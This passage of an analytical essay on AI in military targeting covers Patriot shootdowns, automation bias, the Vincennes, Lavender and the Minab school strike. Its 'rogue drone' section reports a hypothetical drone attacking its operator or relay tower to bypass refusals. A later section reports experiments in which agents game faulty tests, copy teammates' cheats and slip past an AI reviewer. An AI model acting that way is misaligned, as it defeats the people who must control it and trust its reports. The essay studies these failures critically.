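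Nobody had pressed a fire button. Each action made sense on its own: the computer was in the mode that commanders wanted, the batteries obeyed an order, and the launcher fired, as a ready launcher does in automatic mode. But the safeguard had changed the meaning of the order. "Ready" was a preparation in semi-automatic mode but an instruction to fire in automatic mode, and the new procedure relied on one person remembering the difference under pressure.

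An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed the finding to hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained it to do. The board was right that there was a chance to abort, but a safeguard is weak if it works only when someone notices the mistake after launch.

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode was all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it.

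Tight coupling was at least partly necessary because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had probably stopped all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval. No more missiles came, so the coalition never learned how much the restriction would have weakened its defence.

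### What carries over to learned models

Patriot's software followed rules that people could read. Once the Army accepted that the Dhahran error was real, engineers could calculate its size at any hour and correct it within five days. After the loss of the Tornado, they could have narrowed the list of flight characteristics that the software used to classify an object as an anti-radiation missile. A learned classifier has no such list, so developers have to retrain it or put a separate rule around it. Retraining can also change its behaviour on other objects.

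Errors in a learned model can also grow unevenly. The Dhahran error increased by the same amount every hour, so a measurement at eight hours was enough to predict failure at 20. But a vision model that works well in light rain and slightly worse in heavy rain may fail completely in snow, and no one could predict that from the first two results.

A machine learning model trained on recorded flight paths could probably have separated a descending Tornado from a missile better than a very broad set of rules did. It would have helped less with the F/A-18, where the track came from interference and the decisive mistake was about the operating mode.

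The faults that carry over most directly to AI targeting software are those outside the classifier: untested changes of use, equipment that fails without alerting its users, silence treated as evidence, and orders whose effect depends on a hidden setting. AI targeting software has all the connections that make such faults possible. For example, when Maven passes a target to an artillery unit's command system, the two programs have to use the same definition of "approved".

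Training adds a problem that Patriot did not have. Some learned systems search for whatever behaviour earns the highest score. If the score leaves out something the designers cared about, that behaviour may exploit the gap.

### The "rogue drone" story

The best-known illustration of this problem is a drone attack that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a drone tasked with destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a person making the final decision on each one. Willison (2023) preserves the society's original account, in which training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator whose refusals were preventing strikes. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a further step in the story, in which developers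 trained the drone not to attack people and it then attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The Air Force said it had run no such simulation (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said they had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though they still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but the flaw in the goal is real and easy to reproduce on paper.

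Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites and the operator forbids four of the attacks:

| What the drone does | Score if only destroyed sites count | Score with a 1,000-point penalty for attacking the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every refusal | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator, then all ten sites | 100 | −900 |
| Attacks the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

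The designers wanted a drone that destroys the sites a person approves, but the score they wrote counts destroyed sites, so a refusal is only an obstacle to a higher score. The penalty discourages one way of getting around a refusal but not the others. Rewarding the drone for obedience would not solve the problem either. If each refusal it obeyed also earned 10 points, the drone could score just as well by proposing absurd targets for the operator to reject.

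The story also depends on the drone being allowed to attack when it receives no orders. If separate hardware released a weapon only after receiving a positive order, attacking the tower would cut the link and leave the drone unable to score points. This is a much better safeguard than a longer list of penalties, but it would let an enemy jammer stop every attack, which terminal guidance on Ukraine's small drones is meant to prevent. Attacking without a link is less dangerous for those drones, whose operator has already picked the target, than for a drone that searches for its own.

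To learn such a trick, the drone would also need training that let it attack the operator or the tower, and enough attempts to find out that doing so raised its score. A model that only labels missile sites in images cannot take such actions. The danger applies to agents, AI systems that choose and carry out series of actions, and mainly to those that learn by trial and error.

There is evidence that such agents can pursue a score at the expense of a task. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, while showing them a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The models learned to pursue the displayed number and sacrificed the true task, even in settings that had not been part of their training. The experiments did not involve weapons, but military software displays many such numbers.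 An agent that could see a running count of targets processed might learn to raise the count, a failure less dramatic than attacking an operator but much harder to notice.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents like the Patriot shootdowns. In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

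The theory classifies systems by two properties. Interactions are linear if parts affect each other in an expected and visible sequence, and complex if they can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Coupling is loose if there is slack between steps, so that people can pause, substitute or improvise, and tight if there is not. Perrow's examples include these:

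| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Post office | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power station |

Small failures happen everywhere, but a system has to be both complex and tightly coupled for several of them to combine into something nobody understands until it is too late to act. Small failures in a university can combine in strange ways because it is complex, but people have time to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled, so there may be little time to act, but people can usually see what is happening.

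A headquarters that takes hours to check each target is complex but fairly loosely coupled. If it adopts software that finds, ranks and transmits targets within minutes, the coupling tightens while the interactions stay just as complex. Speed alone can therefore move a targeting system into the dangerous category, even if every component becomes more accurate.

Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. The standby procedure before the F/A-18 shootdown is an example. He also saw a conflict over authority. Tightly coupled systems need strict central control because there is no time for debate, but systems with complex interactions need people on the spot who are free to improvise, and the same crew can hardly be trained to do both.

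Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but part of Hawley's own account suggests that they were foreseeable. In 1992, Hawley drafted a paper warning about the use of automatic mode. A specialist on the Army's investigation later said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley thinks researchers can predict the kinds of error very well, but not when they will occur or how often. That seems right, and it makes Perrow's theory less fatalistic, because an army that knows which kinds of accident to expect can change the system.

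Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. Hawley cites Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe on these "high-reliability organizations", which include air traffic control centres and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff watch for small anomalies and treat them as warnings. This is a good objection to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it gives limited reassurance about AI targeting. Flight deck crews practise the same operation thousands of times and see at once whether it worked, while a targeting staff may never learn what it hit. Hawley adds that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organization in 2003 and still did not in 2017, partly because soldiers moved on before they became proficient.

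Perrow's theory is also hard to test. It gives no accident rate for a given degree of complexity or coupling, so a long period without accidents does not refute it. It is more useful for deciding where to add slack than for estimating risk.

### Control-based hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a more practical method, which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which limits the system must keep to and who or what enforces each one, rather than which part might break. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, explains the method and applies it to the Tornado.

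A controller, which can be a person, a program or a whole headquarters, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a model of the thing it controls. For a human operator, that model is a set of beliefs. Accidents occur most often when the model no longer matches reality. The Tornado's crew believed that their transponder worked, the Patriot crew believed that a missile was attacking them, and the battalion headquarters may have believed that the encrypted query would be enough to identify friendly aircraft. Better feedback, rather than better weapons, could have corrected these beliefs.

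The same method can be applied to one AI targeting step. Suppose an officer approves an artillery strike on a truck that a vision model has detected in drone video. The accident to prevent is a shell hitting a truck that is not a valid target. The officer controls the step by approving, holding or cancelling the strike. The feedback is the video, its age, the positions of friendly troops and confirmation that the guns have received each order. An analyst then works through the ways in which control could fail:

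| Failure of control | How it could happen here | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary order is missing | Friendly troops reach the road after approval, and nobody cancels the strike | The software checks friendly positions again just before firing and holds the strike if they are out of date |
| An order is unsafe | The model labels a bus as a military truck, and the officer approves it | The officer sees the original video, and a different kind of sensor has to confirm the identification |
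| An order comes at the wrong time | The officer approves a truck that has since driven away | Approval expires after a fixed time unless the drone still has the truck in view |
| A correct order has no effect | The officer cancels, but jamming stops the message from reaching the guns | The guns fire only after a fresh confirmation, so that a lost message stops the strike |

The third requirement needs a specific time limit, and the analysis shows how to set one. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in three minutes, so anyone who approves firing based on video three minutes old knows very little about what the shell will hit. If the truck is parked, the limit matters less for locating it, but people may have walked up to it since the video was taken.

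The method's main advantage for AI is that none of these requirements depends on the vision model being accurate. Developers may be unable to list everything that could make a model confuse a bus with a truck, but they can still decide what must happen before its answer leads to a shot. However, expiring approvals and fresh confirmations slow the attack, and some valid targets will escape.

The method does not produce a probability, so a commander cannot use it to judge whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. It also depends on people thinking of the right accident to prevent. McCarthy's thesis is only modest evidence that the method reveals more than an ordinary inquiry, because McCarthy already had the British findings and repeated several of their recommendations. McCarthy did usefully add that someone other than the people who loaded the friend-or-foe codes should check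 them, since a crew that tests the equipment against its own wrong codes will find nothing amiss. McCarthy also pointed out that nobody had explained why the Tornado's silence went unnoticed for a whole mission.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Leveson's method assumes that analysts can describe how each controller behaves. Describing them is harder when the controllers are AI agents that read each other's work, because an agent may behave differently in a team than it does alone.

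*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

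Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of that increase to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

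Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record had already marked it as accepted.

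Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most of these experiments relied on a planted cheat, which limits them, but cheating can also start and spread without one. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of research agents in which one found a flaw in the program that checked their mathematical proofs. The system automatically added that agent's false proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

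These results are more relevant to language-model agents that might prepare target files at a headquarters than to a swarm of small drones that run vision models and exchange positions. They barely apply to the drones, which do not read a record of each other's work or look for ways to pass a written test. Suppose each target file must cite two independent sources, but a program checks only the number of sources. One agent cites the same drone image under two report numbers, the program accepts the file, and other agents copy the method. Every file would then appear to have independent confirmation, and an officer who compared several files would be reassured by their consistency.

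That example is invented, and there are good reasons not to assume it would happen. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and every correct solution failed the test, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The habit of cheating did not always last. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on a second problem. No public experiment appears to have tested this with targeting tasks.

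The experiments give a strong reason to test agents in the teams they will work in, because a model that cheated in 7 percent of cases when working alone did so in nearly all of them after one accepted example. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. This is practical for software, where a programmer can write more tests. For a target file, the equivalent would be independent knowledge of what is at the location, and a headquarters that already had this would need the agents much less.

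## How operators and organisations stop checking

A headquarters that uses AI to find targets usually counts on people to catch the software's mistakes. When they let one through, commentators often blame "automation bias", but that is only one of four possible problems:

| Problem | Example | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: accepting a machine's output without enough checking | An analyst accepts the label "missile launcher" although the video shows a bus | The analyst, given time and training |
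| Complacency: paying less attention while monitoring a machine | An analyst looks away and misses the moment when the software starts following the wrong vehicle | The analyst, perhaps with shorter shifts |
| Loss of skill | An analyst looks carefully but no longer has the practice to tell a bus from a launcher | Whoever plans training |
| Removal of staff and procedures | Nobody has the job of looking at the video | Whoever sets posts and rules |

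Automation bias and complacency are problems with how individual operators behave. Loss of skill and understaffing result from decisions made higher up, so telling operators to be more careful will not solve them.

### Why people check less as software improves

Automation bias can make an operator follow a wrong recommendation, or do nothing because the software gave no warning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covers aviation, medicine and the armed forces. The review attributes both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention. They are most likely to skip checks when they are busy with other tasks.

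More accurate software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This may be because few people can keep looking closely for mistakes they almost never see. If checking a target takes 10 minutes and one target in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds a mistake about every 100 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding a mistake takes about 14 twelve-hour shifts.

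Constant, meaningless warnings can also wear down operators' attention. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one repeatedly restarted the machine without knowing it was giving a patient overdoses.

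GZERO Media reports Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of AI at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that initial scepticism may not last.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs.

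Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 19 percent among people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 percent among those with more familiarity, and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this.

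These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A better measure is how often people follow advice they could have seen was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and used that measure to compare them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The difference remained after the researchers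 allowed for the cadets' better practice scores, but they could not establish whether military training caused it.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with advice. The analysis has 516. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

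Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study.

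An Australian experiment found that AI-style labels, right or wrong, made no significant difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to fire a simulated gun. Some films had labels like those of a vision model, and some of these labels were wrong. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and with only 12 films per cadet, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

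Together, these experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI, but a poor guide to how carefully a headquarters checks targets during a war. Participants saw about a dozen cases, with no superior waiting for the next target and no lives at stake. The Australian cadets could also see what the person was carrying, while an analyst reviewing a target built from many reports may have nothing to compare it with. The Israeli experiments compared trust in two sources, so they do not show whether participants approved too many strikes from both.

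### Advice from language models

Advice from a language model may be especially persuasive because it comes with a fluent explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong.

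Explanations do not always help people spot mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. In the Israeli study, more detail made participants as willing to trust the AI as they were to trust a human analyst, but this is an improvement only if the detail also helps them reject bad targets.

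Recent military trials have mostly tested the software's plans rather than how people respond to them. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-3, 97 percent of the best AI software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force team saw no hallucinations. However, Breaking Defense (2025) had reported that some of the fast plans in an earlier Air Force trial were wrong, and that subtle errors take more expertise to catch.

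AI can also produce solutions faster than people can check them. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review a single problem, so in practice software would have to choose which solutions the officer saw.

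Army trials with language models have produced mixed results. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college in which language models helped officers test plans in a wargame, and recommends it as an example for the wider force. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in trials with staff officers at the Army War College, the models could not calculate reliably or reason properly about geography.

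No public military experiment appears to have measured how often officers accept bad advice from a language model. Researchers could measure this by giving officers a mix of sound plans and plans with deliberate errors, then counting the errors they miss and the sound plans they reject.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats at the time, and its crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, when it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The official investigation found that the crew had misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis combat system about the aircraft's height, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

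The ship's own radar showed the aircraft climbing and sending only a civilian identification code, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The crew would have done better to trust the display than their expectations, so the view that machines mislead people does not easily explain this case.

Aegis displayed the aircraft's height and code, but the crew still had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they say that Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The system's way of numbering aircraft may also have contributed to the crew's mistake.

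Aegis assigned a number to every aircraft it tracked. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. The system matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain of the Vincennes asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

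Analysts disagree about how much the mix-up mattered. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats it as one possible explanation for the crew's belief that the airliner was descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that earlier decisions about how to buy and develop the software were central to how it raised the risk of such an accident. This criticism of the design is reasonable because reusing a number within minutes invites confusion even if every figure on the screen is correct. But anyone who had looked up 4131 would have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

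The captain of the Sides had worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, but he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed it had a better picture from Aegis. He trusted Aegis too much without seeing its display, while the Vincennes crew could see the display but misread it. A general rule to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have solved both problems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the opposite mistake to the Vincennes crew by believing a wrong classification.

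### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video, much as Maven marks vehicles.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

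The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups, and the two groups differed. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not statistically significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

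A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
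|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial does not rule out a smaller decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends to an "after" rate of roughly 23 percent, a fall of about five percentage points.

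Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so if the Polish decline was real, they may instead have changed how they searched the video. Zhou cites a study in which people's eyes travelled less far across the video when they used AI. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI could miss growths they were still able to recognise. That would be complacency carried over from working with the software, and reminding doctors to search the whole picture might correct it faster than retraining them.

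The comparison with military analysts has limits. The doctors were looking for growths in the bowel rather than vehicles, they still worked without AI regularly, and they usually got laboratory results on the tissue they removed. Analysts may go months without searching raw video and never learn whether a target was genuine, so their skills could decline faster. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations could erode officers' ability to make complex assessments. That is plausible, but no public study appears to have measured it. An army could do so cheaply by testing the same analysts on raw video every few months.

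### The arithmetic of review

Even alert and skilled reviewers need time. If they share the work evenly, the time available for each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes worked by each ÷ number of targets

Manson puts Maven's capacity at 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. If 50 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 36 minutes of review time per target at the lower number and about 7 minutes at the higher one.

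The table extends the calculation to a 20-person cell like the one in the Army's exercises, and to a headquarters where five lawyers must see every target:

| Targets per day | 50 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 5 lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 minutes | 14 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 7.2 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 43 seconds |

These figures are generous because they leave no time for meals, meetings or new intelligence, and because they assume that each target needs only one review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend careful human review at every stage of the targeting cycle. With three stages, 50 reviewers would have 12 minutes per stage for each target if there were 1,000 targets, and 2.4 minutes if there were 5,000.

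When reviewers have less time for each target, they can approve many more mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of these when they have 36 minutes per target but only 50 percent when they have 7. They would approve 20 wrong targets if they reviewed 1,000 at the slower pace, and 250 if they reviewed 5,000 at the faster one. Reviewing five times as many targets would therefore lead to more than 12 times as many mistakes.

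A sensible headquarters would spend more time on hard targets than on easy ones. If 4,000 of the 5,000 were easy cases, such as tanks in open country, reviewers could spend 3 minutes on each and still have 24 minutes for each of the other 1,000. This could keep high volume from ruining review, but only if someone sorts the targets correctly, because a school that the software has listed as an easy case would get the shortest check.

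An organisation chooses both the number of reviewers and the number of targets. If a force removes 30 of its 50 reviewers because it expects the software to do their work, the remaining 20 will have less time for each target, however conscientious they are. The staff cuts before the Minab school strike raise the same issue. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that an organisation's training, doctrine and procedures can build automation bias into its work. Breaking Defense (2017) reports that Hawley made a similar point about Patriot, calling an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

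### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. They alleged that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target, mainly to confirm it was a man, despite knowing Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), also mentions reports of 37,000 targets and 20-second approvals.

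The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander can make that decision in 20 seconds, so this principle does not contradict the allegation.

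Kahn and colleagues think reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing The Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before approving a target. Such a system scores each person, and lowering the score needed to become a target produces more names and usually more mistakes. If they are right, the most important decision was where to set that score, which came before any officer looked at a name.

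If the alleged error rate was right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking that a target was a man would not have protected a man whom the system had mistaken for a militant.

The volume alone did not force anyone to work so fast. At 20 seconds per name, 50 reviewers could get through 37,000 names in about four hours. At 36 minutes per name, they would need 37 days of 12-hour shifts, which is slow for an army at war but possible. If the allegation is true, the army chose speed over checking, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened, because an officer can follow a rule to approve targets quickly without overtrusting the software.

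This also explains how the allegation and the results of the Israeli experiments could both be true. Individual officers may distrust AI when asked for their own judgement, but approve its targets when their superiors set the pace. Public evidence is not enough to establish how long the reviews took. Logs of how long officers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would help, and the army could publish these figures without identifying anyone.

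### Distrust and calibrated trust

Too little trust can also do harm. If operators ignore a system that performs better than they do, they miss targets, strike the wrong ones, or lose time repeating its work. Browne and Bailey note that people have both overtrusted and undertrusted military automation, depending on how it appears to them and what feedback it gives. The Vincennes crew had correct data that could have prevented the shootdown.

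A reviewer who rejects too much can do worse than one who accepts everything. Suppose software has to label 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 950 right. Accepting every label leaves 50 mistakes. A suspicious reviewer who corrects 30 of these but also changes 95 of the correct labels leaves 115. To do better than accepting every label, this reviewer would have to change fewer than 30 of the 950 correct labels, or about 3 percent.

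A commander might reasonably give up 95 genuine targets to avoid hitting 30 civilian vehicles, because some mistakes matter more than others. But commanders should make this choice deliberately, which requires knowing how many mistakes reviewers catch and how many correct labels they change.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current situation. An average score is not enough, since Maven's users needed to trust it less in snow than in the desert. Users also need information that did not come from the system, enough time to consider that information, and the authority to say no. If they never learn which targets were genuine, they have little basis for adjusting their trust.

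The West Point experiment shows how easily people can seem better calibrated than they are. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in training. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The experiment randomly assigned right and wrong advice to both kinds of adviser, so the "tested" one was no more reliable. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and cadets were right to care about testing. But they were responding to a description, and an exaggerated claim from a manufacturer could mislead them in the same way.

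A headquarters could measure calibration directly by mixing known false targets into the normal queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from firing at them. About 100 false targets would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that reviewers catch. Commanders could run the test at 36 minutes per target and again at 7 to see how much checking they lose when they raise the pace.

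## The Minab school strike as a test case

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Officials have blamed old intelligence, and some have blamed reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from satellite images, a UN mission and anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

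### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Its conversion is the best-documented part of the case because anyone with satellite images can check it. The Washington Post reported in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The New York Times dates the barrier to between 2013 and 2016, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

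Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Archived copies of the school's website place it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Neither location would have made the school itself a lawful target.

### The 2019 note and the ignored warnings

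The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of possible targets. Each site has a number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

An American analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The building came up for review several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

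A CNN source gave a similar account, saying that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two news organisations have reported this gap between surveillance and the database, though they may have relied on some of the same people. Senator Tim Kaine also raised the 2019 concerns in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, but the letter cites public reporting and so is not independent confirmation (Kaine, 2026).

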